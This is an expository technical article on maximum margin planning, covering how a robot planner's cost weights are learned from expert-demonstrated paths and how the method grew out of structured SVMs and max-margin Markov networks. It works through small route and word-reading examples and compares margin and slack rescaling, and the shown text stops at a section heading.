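# Loss-augmented planning and the structured SVM foundations of maximum margin planning

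## Learning a planner's costs from demonstrated paths

Maximum margin planning is a method for learning a path planner's costs from paths that an expert has chosen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) proposed it in *Maximum Margin Planning*, with outdoor mobile robots in mind. It belongs to imitation learning, the study of algorithms that learn behaviour from demonstrations. Its mathematics comes from structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts outputs with many interdependent parts, such as the grammatical tags of a sentence or, here, the steps of a route.

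### Cost maps and the trouble with tuning them

The software of such a robot often has two parts. A perception system turns sensor readings into descriptions of the ground: elevation, slope, colour, the density of laser returns. A planning system then uses a cost map, a grid in which each cell's number represents how undesirable it is to enter. The planner finds the route from start to goal with the lowest total cost, without listing every possible route. Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, spreads outward from the start and keeps the lowest total found so far for each cell, and A* speeds this up with an estimate of the remaining cost. Once the costs are set, finding the route is mechanical. Learning a cost map therefore matters for robots with a separate planner, though not every current robot has one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a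 range from structured pipelines to models that learn to map sensor data directly to actions.

The hard step between perception and planning is setting the costs. Somebody has to decide how many extra metres of gravel a robot should cross to avoid one metre of tall grass, and has to weigh every feature this way at once, because the planner trades them all off against each other. Ratliff and colleagues report that engineers write heuristics by hand and validate them "painstakingly" by watching what the robot does. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, also calls hand-programming cost functions difficult and time-consuming. Driving poses a similar problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a highway driver balances (following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane) and admit that,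 although they drive competently, they could not confidently write down the weights.

Demonstrating a path requires none of this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out that experts can demonstrate a task even when they don't know how to program it. The project page *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, gives two examples in which a user draws a path on a satellite image. One path keeps to a road, and the other leaves the road quickly and reaches the goal under the cover of trees. Each drawing settles dozens of trade-offs that the user never has to state.

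An alternative to learning costs is behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to copy the expert's action in each situation. Bagnell objects that a purely reactive learner loses the planner's ability to reason far ahead, and that its errors compound. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per decision in the situations that the expert met. Ideally, it would make about Tε mistakes over T decisions, but a single early mistake can carry the robot into situations absent from the training data, where it errs more often, and the guarantee worsens to the order of T²ε. A planner with sensible costs can compute a new route from wherever the robot ends up.

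### States, features and visitation counts

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states x (here, cells), actions a (moves to a neighbouring cell), transition probabilities p(x′ | x, a) for reaching x′ after taking action a in state x, a distribution s over starting states, and a cost for each state-action pair. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. On a map where every move succeeds, a policy and a starting cell determine one path.

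To make costs learnable, Ratliff and colleagues describe each state-action pair by a short list of numbers, its features f(x, a), and take the cost to be a weighted sum of them:

cost(x, a) = w · f(x, a).

The cost weights w are the only thing to learn. The same weights apply to every cell, so a cell the expert never crossed still gets a cost from its features.

Visitation counts describe what a path or policy does. The count μ(x, a) is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state x. Counts cannot be arbitrary, since whatever arrives in a state must also leave it. For every state x′ before the goal,

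s(x′) + Σ μ(x, a) p(x′ | x, a) = Σ μ(x′, a),

where the left-hand sum runs over all state-action pairs and the right-hand sum over the actions in x′. Discounting, where a problem has it, can go into the transition probabilities. If the features of all state-action pairs form the columns of a matrix F, then Fμ is the vector of total features, and the total cost of the path or policy is w · Fμ. The cost is thus linear in the weights and also linear in the counts.

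A small directed graph makes this concrete. It has exactly three routes from a start S to a goal G:

- the expert path S, e1, e2, e3, e4, e5, G, with 6 steps and no grass;
- the shortcut S, e1, g1, g2, G, with 4 steps, two of them onto grass;
- the detour S, e1, e2, b1, b2, b3, b4, e5, G, with 8 steps and no grass.

Entering any cell costs w₁, and entering a grass cell costs an additional w₂. The graph has 14 possible moves, so μ is a list of 14 numbers. For the expert path, six of them are 1 and the rest are 0. The matrix F has two rows, one filled with ones and one with a 1 only for the moves into g1 and g2. Multiplying F by μ gives total features of (6, 0) for the expert path, (4, 2) for the shortcut and (8, 0) for the detour. Counts can also be fractions. For example, a policy that chooses between the expert path and the shortcut with equal probability at e1 has total features (5, 1).

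### Many costs explain the same path

The natural demand on the weights is that they make the expert path optimal. Here that means 6w₁ ≤ 4w₁ + 2w₂ and 6w₁ ≤ 8w₁, which simplifies to

w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0.

A whole wedge of the plane satisfies this, and its members are far from equivalent.

| Cost weights (w₁, w₂) | Expert path | Shortcut | Detour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three tie |
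| (1, 0.5) | 6 | 5 | 8 | shortcut |
| (1, 1) | 6 | 6 | 8 | expert path and shortcut tie |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | expert path and detour tie |
| (1, 2) | 6 | 8 | 8 | expert path |
| (10, 20) | 60 | 80 | 80 | expert path |
| (1, 100) | 6 | 204 | 8 | expert path |

Zero weights satisfy the demand on any map, because they make every path optimal. Requiring the expert path to have a strictly lower total than every other path rules out zero weights and ties, but it still leaves a wedge of possible weights, w₂ > w₁ > 0. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number scales every total equally and doesn't change any plan. But the ratio of w₂ to w₁ can be anything above 1, and it does affect plans. A robot that treats grass as twice as bad as an ordinary step will behave quite differently elsewhere from one that treats it as a hundred times as bad.

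Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward (the negative of a cost) from observed behaviour, has had this ambiguity from the start. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. More demonstrations of the expert path on the same map therefore do not resolve the ambiguity.

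Operations researchers call the same problem inverse optimization. According to *Inverse Optimization* by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), Burton and Toint were estimating the costs of road segments from observed shortest paths as early as 1992. A common method in that literature starts from a prior guess and moves to the nearest parameters that make the observed decision optimal. On the three-route graph, a prior guess of (1, 0.5) would move to (0.75, 0.75), on the edge of the wedge, where the shortcut costs exactly as much as the expert path. The expert path is then optimal, but the planner may still take the shortcut. Chan and colleagues also note that comparing the observed decision with every alternative is impractical in general. For example, a grid of 20 by 20 cells has more than 35 billion routes between opposite corners, even if the robot may only move right and down.

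### Margins and feature matching before 2006

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by characterizing all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the expected cost from then on must be no higher after the expert's action than after any other action. In the example, only e1 and e2 offer a choice. At e1, moving to e2 leads to costs of 5w₁ and moving to g1 leads to costs of 3w₁ + 2w₂. At e2, the choice is between costs of 4w₁ and 6w₁. These comparisons give the two inequalities already found.

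To choose among the remaining rewards, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes heuristics that separate the observed policy from the others as far as possible, which turns the problem into a linear program. The version Martin teaches in his lectures maximizes the gap between the best and second-best actions in the same state. This use of margins came six years before maximum margin planning. How well this heuristic works depends on how the gaps are added up. The gap is 2w₂ − 2w₁ at e1 and 2w₁ at e2, so their sum is 2w₂, which doesn't depend on the step cost w₁. With both weights limited to at most 1, the pair (0, 1) scores as well as (0.5, 1), although under (0, 1) the detour ties with the expert path. Penalizing large weights would make the result worse on this graph, because w₁ contributes nothing to the sum and the penalty would push it to zero.

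Abbeel and Ng changed the goal to finding a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. They assume that the expert is trying to optimize an unknown reward that is linear in known features. Matching the expert's expected total features is then enough, and the true weights don't have to be found. If the difference between the two policies' vectors of expected totals has length at most ε, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the policies differ in value by at most ε.

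Their algorithm alternates between guessing weights and planning. Each guess is the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, a problem that Abbeel and Ng identify with training a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap). The planner then finds the best policy for the new weights, and that policy joins the list. Suppose that on the three-route graph, leaving discounting aside, the list starts with the shortcut:

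1. The weights that most favour the expert path over the shortcut are about (−0.71, 0.71). Steps now have a negative cost, so the planner returns the longest route, the detour.
2. The weights that best separate the expert path from both the shortcut and the detour are about (0.45, 0.89), and each alternative now costs 0.89 more than the expert path. The planner returns the expert path.
3. No weights can make the expert path cheaper than itself. The margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

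Abbeel and Ng prove that this loop ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also give a variant that replaces the margin step with a simple projection. The loop produces a list of policies. A designer can pick one, or the robot can mix them at random to match the expert's totals.

A robot can match the expert's totals on average without ever taking the expert's path. If g1 and g2 were bare ground, the shortcut would have totals of (4, 0), and a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour would average exactly (6, 0). On average, it would equal the expert under every choice of weights. That is a complete success if the goal is to match the expert's underlying reward, but a failure if the robot is meant to drive where the expert drove. Maximum margin planning could not reproduce the expert path on that map either,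 because no single cost per step gives six steps a lower total than both four and eight. However, its objective would count the result as an error, whereas feature matching would not.

### One set of weights for many maps

Ratliff and colleagues further distinguished their work by its training data, which contain many planning problems. This distinction is probably the more important one for a robot that has to work in new places. Each example i has its own states, transitions, feature matrix Fᵢ, start, goal, and expert path with visitation counts μᵢ. The features must have the same meaning in every example, and all the examples share one weight vector w. The aim is to plan well on maps and goals that are not in the data.

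Abbeel and Ng's procedure returns policies for the process on which it ran, and a policy for one map does not specify actions on another. Their guarantee does not cover reusing a weight vector from one of the rounds, and the first round above shows how odd such a vector can be. Ng and Russell's linear program does return a reward, but that reward is chosen to separate one policy from the alternatives in a single process.

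Using several maps also reduces the ambiguity. Suppose a second map has a direct route of 4 steps, one of them onto grass, and a detour of 14 steps on bare ground. Weights of (1, 2) give these routes costs of 6 and 14, and weights of (1, 100) give them costs of 104 and 14, so two cost functions that agreed completely on the first map now lead the robot along different routes. If the expert takes the direct route, then 4w₁ + w₂ < 14w₁, and the two demonstrations together confine the ratio of w₂ to w₁ to between 1 and 10. However many maps are used, the demonstrations may not fully determine the weights, and if the experts are inconsistent, there may be no weights that satisfy every example.

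Matching features also means being near-optimal for every linear cost at once, which Ratliff and colleagues consider a strong requirement. They prefer to imitate the expert's output directly, without assuming that a true reward lies behind it. To do this, they need a measure of how far a planned path departs from the expert path, which they call the loss. They then require the expert path to beat each alternative by a margin that grows with that alternative's loss.

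## How structured prediction made the margin grow with the loss

Ratliff and colleagues borrowed this requirement from structured prediction, where a typical task is to read a handwritten word. The underlying method, the support vector machine, originally separated only two classes. Researchers extended it first to many classes and then to outputs with many parts, at which point the margin began to depend on the loss.

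### From two classes to many

A binary support vector machine can be trained to tell patches of grass (labelled +1) from patches of gravel (−1). It computes θ · x + β from a patch's features x, using learned weights θ and an offset β, and classifies the patch as grass if the result is positive. Many choices of θ and β may classify all the training patches correctly. Training selects the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the classes.

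The support vector machine requires a result of at least +1 for every grass patch and at most −1 for every gravel patch. Moving straight across the strip by a distance d changes the result by d‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The result changes by 2 across the whole strip, from −1 to +1, so the strip is 2/‖θ‖ wide. The widest strip therefore comes from the shortest weight vector that meets the requirements. Suppose greenness is the only feature, the greenest gravel patch measures 1 and the least green grass patch measures 5. Then θ = 0.5 and β = −1.5, which puts the boundary at 3 and makes the strip 4 wide.

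Real classes often overlap, so the method allows violations. An example's slack ξ is the amount by which it misses its requirement. Under the weights above, a grass patch with a greenness of 2 gets a result of −0.5 and a slack of 1.5. In the standard formulation, given in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), training minimizes the squared length of θ plus a penalty for slack. A constant C sets how heavily training penalizes slack compared with a narrower strip.

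Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, extended the margin to many classes and trained them all together, where most earlier methods had split the task into separate binary problems. Papers in this field usually give each class a score and predict the class with the highest one. With the sign changed, each class y has a cost w · f(y), where f(y) is a vector of features describing how the class fits the input, and the prediction is the cheapest class. The correct class yᵢ of each training example i must then be cheaper than every wrong class by a margin γ that is as large as possible:

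maximize γ subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and w · f(y) − w · f(yᵢ) ≥ γ for every example i and every wrong class y.

The limit on ‖w‖ is necessary because doubling the weights would otherwise double the margin. Dividing the weights by γ turns the required margin into 1 and the limit into ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, so maximizing the margin again means finding the shortest weight vector. Crammer and Singer also used a single slack for each example, shared by all its wrong classes. The class with the worst violation alone determines that slack, which matters when some mistakes are worse than others.

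### Outputs with many parts

An eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible readings, or about 209 billion. If each reading were a class, it would need its own constraint for each training word. A fixed margin would also treat a reading with one wrong letter the same as a reading with eight.

The lowest-cost reading is still easy to find if the cost is a sum of local terms. One set of terms can measure how badly each letter fits its image, and another how badly neighbouring letters fit together. The Viterbi algorithm then works from left to right. For each letter that could stand at the current position, it keeps only the lowest-cost beginning that ends in that letter. An eight-letter word takes seven steps, each with 26 × 26 pairs of letters to check, for a total of 4,732 comparisons. This is a shortest-path problem on a map with eight columns of 26 cells, where every word is a route from left to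 right.

Taskar, Guestrin and Koller, in *Max-Margin Markov Networks* (2003), found a way to train such a model with margins. A Markov network is a graph whose nodes are the labels to predict and whose edges join labels that interact directly. For a word, it is a chain of letters. Taskar and colleagues used the Hamming loss, the number of wrong labels, and required the margin to grow in proportion to it:

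maximize γ subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and w · f(y) − w · f(yᵢ) ≥ γ Lᵢ(y) for every example i and every output y.

If the correct word is "cat", the reading "cot" must cost at least γ more and the reading "dig" at least 3γ more. Dividing by γ as before, and adding slack, gives the full training problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to w · f(y) − w · f(yᵢ) ≥ Lᵢ(y) − ξᵢ for every example i and every output y.

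Setting y to the correct output gives 0 ≥ −ξᵢ, so the constraints already keep the slack from going negative. The problem is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers exist for such programs, but none can list 209 billion constraints per word. Altun and Hofmann's *Large Margin Methods for Label Sequence Learning* extended multiclass support vector machines to sequences at about the same time. Taskar and colleagues note that earlier margin-based formulations for sequences also had exponentially many constraints.

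### Replacing whole outputs with marginals

The way around this goes through the dual, a companion problem that has the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the variables are non-negative numbers αᵢ(y), one for each output of each example, and the dual is:

maximize Σᵢ Σ_y αᵢ(y) Lᵢ(y) − ½ ‖ Σᵢ Σ_y αᵢ(y) [f(y) − f(yᵢ)] ‖² subject to Σ_y αᵢ(y) = C for every example i.

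At the optimum, the vector inside the norm is the weight vector w. A wrong output with a positive α therefore raises the cost of any feature it has more of than the correct output.

The dual has as many variables as the original has constraints, so nothing is gained yet. But Taskar and colleagues noticed that the α values of one example behave like probabilities multiplied by C. They are non-negative and have a fixed total, and the objective uses them only to compute an expected loss and expected features. The loss is a sum over letters and the features are sums over letters and neighbouring pairs. To compute both expectations, it is enough to know the marginals: how much weight falls on each letter at each position, and how much on each pair of letters at each pair of neighbouring positions. Written out for positions j and k,

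- qⱼ(a) is the total αᵢ(y) of all outputs with letter a at position j;
- qⱼₖ(a, b) is the total αᵢ(y) of all outputs with a at position j and b at position k.

An eight-letter word has 208 marginals of the first kind and 4,732 of the second, so 4,940 variables replace 209 billion. The new variables must agree with one another. For each letter b at position k, the pairs ending in b must add up to the weight on b itself:

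Σₐ qⱼₖ(a, b) = qₖ(b).

On the map with eight columns, the pair marginals divided by C are visitation counts, and this condition means that whatever enters a cell must also leave it.

A three-letter example shows why the loss and the features both have to decompose. Let the correct word be "cat" and take C = 1. Suppose the weight is split equally between "bat" and "cab" in one case, and between "bab" and "cat" in another. In both cases, the first letter is b or c with weight ½ each, the middle letter is always a, and the last is t or b with weight ½ each. The marginals over neighbouring pairs are also the same. The expected Hamming loss is 1 in both cases, because the first has two words with one error each and the second has one word with two errors and one with none. But with a loss that is 1 for any misread word, the expected loss is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so no formula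 based on these marginals can compute it. The same problem arises with a feature that depends on the first and last letters together. Handling either would require marginals over larger groups of letters.

### Why loops make the method approximate

Taskar and colleagues prove that if the network is a forest (a graph without loops), such as a chain of letters, the smaller problem has the same optimal weights as the original. This is because, without loops, marginals that agree with their neighbours always belong to a distribution over whole outputs. One can rebuild that distribution by choosing one label, then the next given the first, and so on along the edges.

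This fails even on a triangle, where there are three labels, each 0 or 1, with an edge between every two. If each edge puts half its weight on (0, 1) and half on (1, 0), then every label has equal weight on 0 and 1, and all the conditions hold. Yet no distribution over outputs has these marginals, because three labels with only two possible values cannot all differ. On a graph with loops, the smaller dual therefore includes combinations that correspond to no distribution, and its solution may differ from the true one.

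Triangulating the graph and adding variables for the resulting groups of labels restores exactness. Triangulating means adding edges until every loop of more than three labels has a shortcut. For a loop of four labels, one extra edge creates two groups of three. But with 26 possible letters, each group of three needs 17,576 variables, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the group, so triangulation is practical only for chains and sparse graphs.

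On densely connected graphs, Taskar and colleagues accept the approximation and report that its solutions are often very accurate. Finley and Joachims later studied approximate training more generally in *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable*. They distinguish methods that consider too few outputs, such as greedy search, from methods that consider too many, such as the approximate dual.

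The loops here are loops of interaction between labels. A grid map contains loops of a different kind, but each step along a route constrains only the next, as in a chain, so the flow conditions on the visitation counts are exact.

### The 2003 experiments

Taskar and colleagues tested the method on about 6,100 handwritten words from 150 people, averaging about eight letters each. Each letter was an image of 16 by 8 black or white pixels. They divided the words into ten folds, trained on one fold of about 600 words at a time, and tested on the remaining 5,500 or so.

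The main comparison was with conditional random fields, which *Conditional Random Fields*, by Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, had introduced for labelling sequences. A conditional random field also adds up local costs, and it gives each output a probability proportional to e raised to minus its cost. Training maximizes the probability of the correct outputs without taking a loss into account. With the same plain pixel features, max-margin Markov networks had an error rate 16% lower.

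The larger figure in the paper, an error rate 45% below that of conditional random fields, reflects both richer features and a different training method. The factored dual uses features only through their dot products, so a kernel, a function that computes dot products in a much larger feature space, can replace those products. A cubic kernel in effect adds products of up to three pixels as features. For 128 pixels there are about 350,000 such products, which Taskar and colleagues considered too many for conditional random fields. The paper's results roughly separate the effect of the features from that of the training method. A multiclass support vector machine with the cubic kernel, which classified each letter separately, did about as well as the max-margin network with plain pixels. Combining the kernel with the sequence reduced the error by about another third.

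The second test used web pages from four computer science departments. Models were trained on three departments and tested on the fourth, where they labeled each page as a course, faculty, student, project or other page. Margin training reduced the error rate by 40% compared with relational Markov networks, which used the same features and modeled the labels of linked pages jointly, but learned by maximizing likelihood. The error rate was also 51% below that of a multiclass support vector machine that used only the words. Links between pages form loops, so these results came from the approximate version. The 40% figure isolates the effect of the training method better than the 45% figure does, although four departments are a small sample.

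Later comparisons were less dramatic. In *Comparisons of Sequence Labeling Algorithms and Extensions*, Nguyen and Guo found that a structured support vector machine outperformed the other methods. Balamurugan, Shevade and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Sequence-Tagging Trainers*, point out that the methods in that comparison had used different features. They ran their own tests on five data sets, using the same features for every method. They recommend margin training where accuracy matters and conditional random fields where likelihood matters. But they also found comparable accuracy with the averaged perceptron, a much simpler procedure that adjusts the weights after each mistake and uses no margin or loss.

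### Two ways to use the loss

In *Support Vector Machine Learning for Interdependent and Structured Output Spaces*, Tsochantaridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2004) generalized the approach to outputs of any kind. Their structural support vector machine requires a feature vector for each pair of input and output, a bounded loss, and a procedure for finding the output that most violates its constraint. They trained it with a cutting-plane method, which adds violated constraints a few at a time. One of their examples is parsing, where the output is a tree showing a sentence's grammar. Parses are usually measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the parser finds. This score is not a sum over nodes, so the factored dual cannot handle it. In their longer paper, *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent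 Output Variables*, Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005) named this restriction on the loss as the limit of Taskar's method.

The loss can enter the constraints in two ways. Margin rescaling keeps Taskar's rule that the margin grows with the loss, and applies it to any loss. Slack rescaling uses a fixed margin of 1 and multiplies each violation by the loss. Let the gap g(y) = w · f(y) − w · f(yᵢ) be the extra cost of a wrong output y compared with the correct output yᵢ.

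| | Margin rescaling | Slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint on each wrong output | g(y) ≥ Lᵢ(y) − ξᵢ | g(y) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ / Lᵢ(y) |
| Gap needed to avoid any charge | Lᵢ(y) | 1 |
| Charge if the gap is too small | Lᵢ(y) − g(y) | Lᵢ(y) × (1 − g(y)) |

In both cases, the slack of an example is the largest charge among its wrong outputs, or zero if none has a charge. The two rules give the same charge when the loss is 1. For larger losses, slack rescaling charges more than margin rescaling when the wrong output has a lower cost than the correct one, and less when it has a higher cost.

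Tsochantaridis and colleagues objected to margin rescaling from the start. Every increase in the loss raises the required margin, so outputs that the model would never confuse with the correct one can still have a large influence. In 2004 they called this "in our opinion, a potential disadvantage". In 2005 they stated more firmly that an output with a large loss can dominate the slack even when its cost is far from the lowest.

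The following example shows how. The correct word is again "cat", and no other output incurs a larger charge than these three.

| Reading | Loss | Gap | Charge under margin rescaling | Charge under slack rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cot | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| cab | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| dig | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | none |
| Slack of the example | | | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The model currently reads the word as "cot", which has a lower cost than the correct reading, "cat". Under margin rescaling, "dig" sets the slack even though its cost is already 1.2 higher than that of "cat". Raising the cost of "cot" would correct the prediction but leave the slack at 1.8. Sarawagi and Gupta (2008), in *Accurate Max-Margin Training for Structured Output Spaces*, trace the problem to the outputs sharing one slack. Once a difficult output has raised it, separating the others does not improve the training objective.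 Under slack rescaling, "dig" no longer affects the slack, and "cot" sets it instead.

### The price of slack rescaling

The case for margin rescaling is computational. Training has to search repeatedly for the output with the largest charge, a step known as loss-augmented inference. *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling* (Choi, Meshi and Srebro, 2015) explains that margin rescaling maximizes a sum of two quantities in this search, while slack rescaling maximizes their product. If the loss and the cost are both sums over the same parts, then so is their difference, and the algorithm that makes predictions can also find the output with the largest charge. The product in slack rescaling does not split into a sum over those parts.

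The Viterbi algorithm fails on the product because it can no longer safely discard the beginning with the lower charge. Suppose two beginnings of a word end in the same letter. The first has one error and costs 1 less than the correct beginning, and the second has two errors and costs 0.4 less. Under margin rescaling their charges so far are 2 and 2.4, and the second stays higher whatever follows, since the rest of the word adds the same amount to both. Under slack rescaling, the charges are 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 if the rest is correct. If the rest adds two errors at no extra cost, they are 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, so the first is now higher. Dijkstra's algorithm would fail on a map for the same reason.

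In *Efficient Algorithms for Exact Inference in Sequence Labeling SVMs*, Bauer, Görnitz and colleagues give an exact inference algorithm for sequences. It stores the best partial labeling for each possible number of errors so far and applies the loss only at the end. The algorithm runs in polynomial time but works only for losses that depend on the number of errors.

Sarawagi and Gupta proposed a more general approximation, which repeats the easier search with the loss multiplied by different constants λ and keeps the best output found. Choi and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can guarantee finding the worst output, however many constants it tries. Suppose three outputs have losses of 1, 3 and 5, and their values of 1 − g(y) are 5, 2.9 and 1. The products are 5, 8.7 and 5, so the second output is the worst. For the search to return it, λ would have to be both at least 1.05, to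 rank it above the first output, and at most 0.95, to rank it above the third. Choi and colleagues instead use a search that can also exclude outputs by linear limits on the loss and 1 − g(y). This search finds the worst output exactly, and in many cases it takes little more computation.

Margin rescaling has remained much more common in practice, according to *Efficient Structured Surrogate Loss and Regularization in Structured Prediction* (2018), which argues that slack rescaling predicts better. Although margin rescaling has the easier search, *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) identifies that search as the bottleneck of structured support vector machines, since each training step needs a full Viterbi pass whose running time grows with the square of the number of possible labels. The search is also exact only because the designer chose suitable features. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine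 Learning* (2026) describes models that replace the linear cost with a deep network. The network can learn interactions among all the labels, but the search becomes approximate and the training problem is no longer convex, so training may not find the best weights.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Choosing a suitable loss has helped more consistently than choosing between slack and margin rescaling. In their parsing test, Tsochantaridis and colleagues reached an F1 score of 86.2 when every wrong tree counted equally. With a loss based on F1, they reached 88.5 under slack rescaling and 88.4 under margin rescaling, but that 0.1-point difference means little on 163 test sentences. In a test on finding names in Spanish news text, both kinds of rescaling had an error rate of 5.1%. They say the rates matched because most of the outputs that shaped the solution had a single wrong label,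 which gives a loss of 1, where the two kinds of rescaling are identical.

Choi and Stratos (2017), in *Handling Large Structural Costs in Neural Networks with Slack Rescaling*, saw the same pattern in a neural parser that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. They note that accuracy falls from 91% to 79.4% if training ignores how wrong each parse is. Margin rescaling got 91.0% of labelled links correct and slack rescaling got 90.7%. A hybrid that falls back on margin rescaling when slack rescaling finds no violation reached 91.2%.

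Sarawagi and Gupta did find a clear advantage for slack rescaling on some tasks. It reduced the share of mislabelled words from 12.3% to 10.0% when labelling the parts of bibliographic citations, and from 17.1% to 15.7% for postal addresses. On a standard set of news text, it was no better (2.95% against 2.89%). Their explanation is that margin rescaling suffers when the features tie together more labels than the loss does. In the "cat" example, if each letter had its own cost, the output with the largest charge would have the most damaging letter at every position. It would include the wrong o or something at least as bad, so "dig" could not hide the mistake. Costs on pairs of letters break this, because they can give a combination such as "dog" a high cost. Consistent with this explanation, removing the pair features lowered the F1 score for whole names in the news text only from 84.7 to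 81, but lowered the corresponding score for citations from 75 to 44.

Routes fall in between. Their costs and losses can both be sums over single steps, but the steps also have to connect. One path can contain two wrong turns at different places, which both add to its penalty, but it cannot combine alternatives that exclude each other. On the three-route graph, let the loss count the cells that the expert did not visit, which is 2 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour. With weights of (0.5, 0.4), the expert path costs 3, the shortcut 2.8 and the detour 4, so the planner wrongly takes the shortcut. Margin rescaling gives the shortcut a penalty of 2.2 and the detour a penalty of 3. The detour therefore sets the slack, and the quickest way to reduce it is to raise the cost of a step, which at first makes the shortcut look even better. Training begins to correct the actual mistake only after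 the detour's penalty has fallen below the shortcut's. Slack rescaling would give the shortcut a penalty of 2.4 and the detour none, but an ordinary planner could not carry out the search it requires.

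## The maximum margin planning problem as a quadratic program

For planning, Ratliff and colleagues chose margin rescaling, which requires the cost of every alternative path to exceed the expert path's cost by at least the alternative's loss. Their training problem has the same form as the one for reading words, and each part of it corresponds to something on the map.

| Reading a word | Planning a route |
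|---|---|
| Input: images of the letters | A map with its features, start and goal |
| Output: a sequence of letters | A path, or a policy where moves can fail |
| Features f(y) of a whole reading | Features added up along the path, Fμ |
| Loss: number of wrong letters | Loss: departures from the expert path, l · μ |
| Prediction by the Viterbi algorithm | Prediction by a planner such as A* |

The vector l holds one non-negative number l(x, a) for each state-action pair, which is added to a path's loss each time the path uses that pair. To count visited cells that the expert did not visit, the designer sets l(x, a) to 1 for every move into such a cell and to 0 for all other moves. To penalize wrong decisions instead, the designer can make l(x, a) positive for any action that differs from the expert's in a state that the expert reaches. Both losses are linear in the visitation counts, as the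 rest of the derivation requires.

### The 2006 objective

Let Gᵢ be the set of visitation counts that some policy on map i can produce. With n examples, and with rewards converted to costs, the training problem is:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢ ξᵢ^q

subject to w · Fᵢμᵢ ≤ min over μ in Gᵢ of (w · Fᵢμ − lᵢ · μ) + ξᵢ for every example i.

The left-hand side of the constraint is the cost of the expert path, and the minimum on the right is the lowest loss-augmented cost of any policy. If the constraint holds for the policy with the lowest loss-augmented cost, it holds for all the others, so each example needs only one constraint instead of one per path. As before, C sets the penalty on slack (Ratliff and colleagues write it as γ).

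The exponent q is 1 or 2. With q = 1 the penalty is proportional to the slack, and with q = 2 it is proportional to the squared slack, so large violations weigh much more than small ones. The weights βᵢ account for path length, which varies between examples, unlike the length of the readings of one word. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues used q = 2 and set βᵢ to 1/Lᵢ^q, where Lᵢ is the number of steps in the expert path, so that the penalty depends on slack per step. Suppose a path of 6 steps has a slack of 3 and a path of 600 steps has a slack of 60. Without the weights, the penalties would be 9 and 3,600, and the long path would dominate training. With the weights, they are 0.25 and 0.01, so the short path counts for more because it has more slack per step.

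On the three-route graph, where the shortcut has a loss of 2 and the detour a loss of 4, the constraint amounts to two requirements:

6w₁ ≤ 4w₁ + 2w₂ − 2 + ξ and 6w₁ ≤ 8w₁ − 4 + ξ.

Without slack, the constraints simplify to w₂ ≥ w₁ + 1 and w₁ ≥ 2, and the shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (2, 3). A wedge of weights made the expert path optimal, but this program has a single solution. That solution depends on C, as the following table shows for q = 1 and β = 1.

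| C | Weights | Slack | Expert path | Shortcut | Detour | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 | shortcut |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.4) | 1.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 9.6 | expert path |
| 4 or more | (2, 3) | 0 | 12 | 14 | 16 | expert path |

If C is below 1.5, the weights that minimize the objective have a small norm but send the robot through the grass, even though other weights would produce the correct plan. The program therefore removes the ambiguity of the demonstrations, but it requires the designer to choose C and the loss.

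### The hardest alternative as a linear program

The constraint still contains a minimum over all policies, and a standard solver cannot handle that directly. But the flow conditions on visitation counts describe the set Gᵢ exactly. Writing c̃(x, a) = w · f(x, a) − l(x, a) for the loss-augmented cost, and leaving out the index i, the hardest alternative is the solution of this linear program:

minimize Σ c̃(x, a) μ(x, a)

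subject to μ(x, a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ μ(x′, a) − Σ μ(x, a) p(x′ | x, a) = s(x′) for every state x′ before the goal.

The second sum in the constraint runs over all state-action pairs. The program has one variable per state-action pair and one equation per state. It also allows fractional counts, but these cannot lower the minimum cost. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search* that feasible counts correspond one to one with stationary policies, which follow the same rule at every time step. A fractional solution is therefore a policy that sometimes chooses at random, and its cost is at least that of the best path it mixes. The marginals on the triangle of labels had no such correspondence with real outputs.

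### From visitation counts to values

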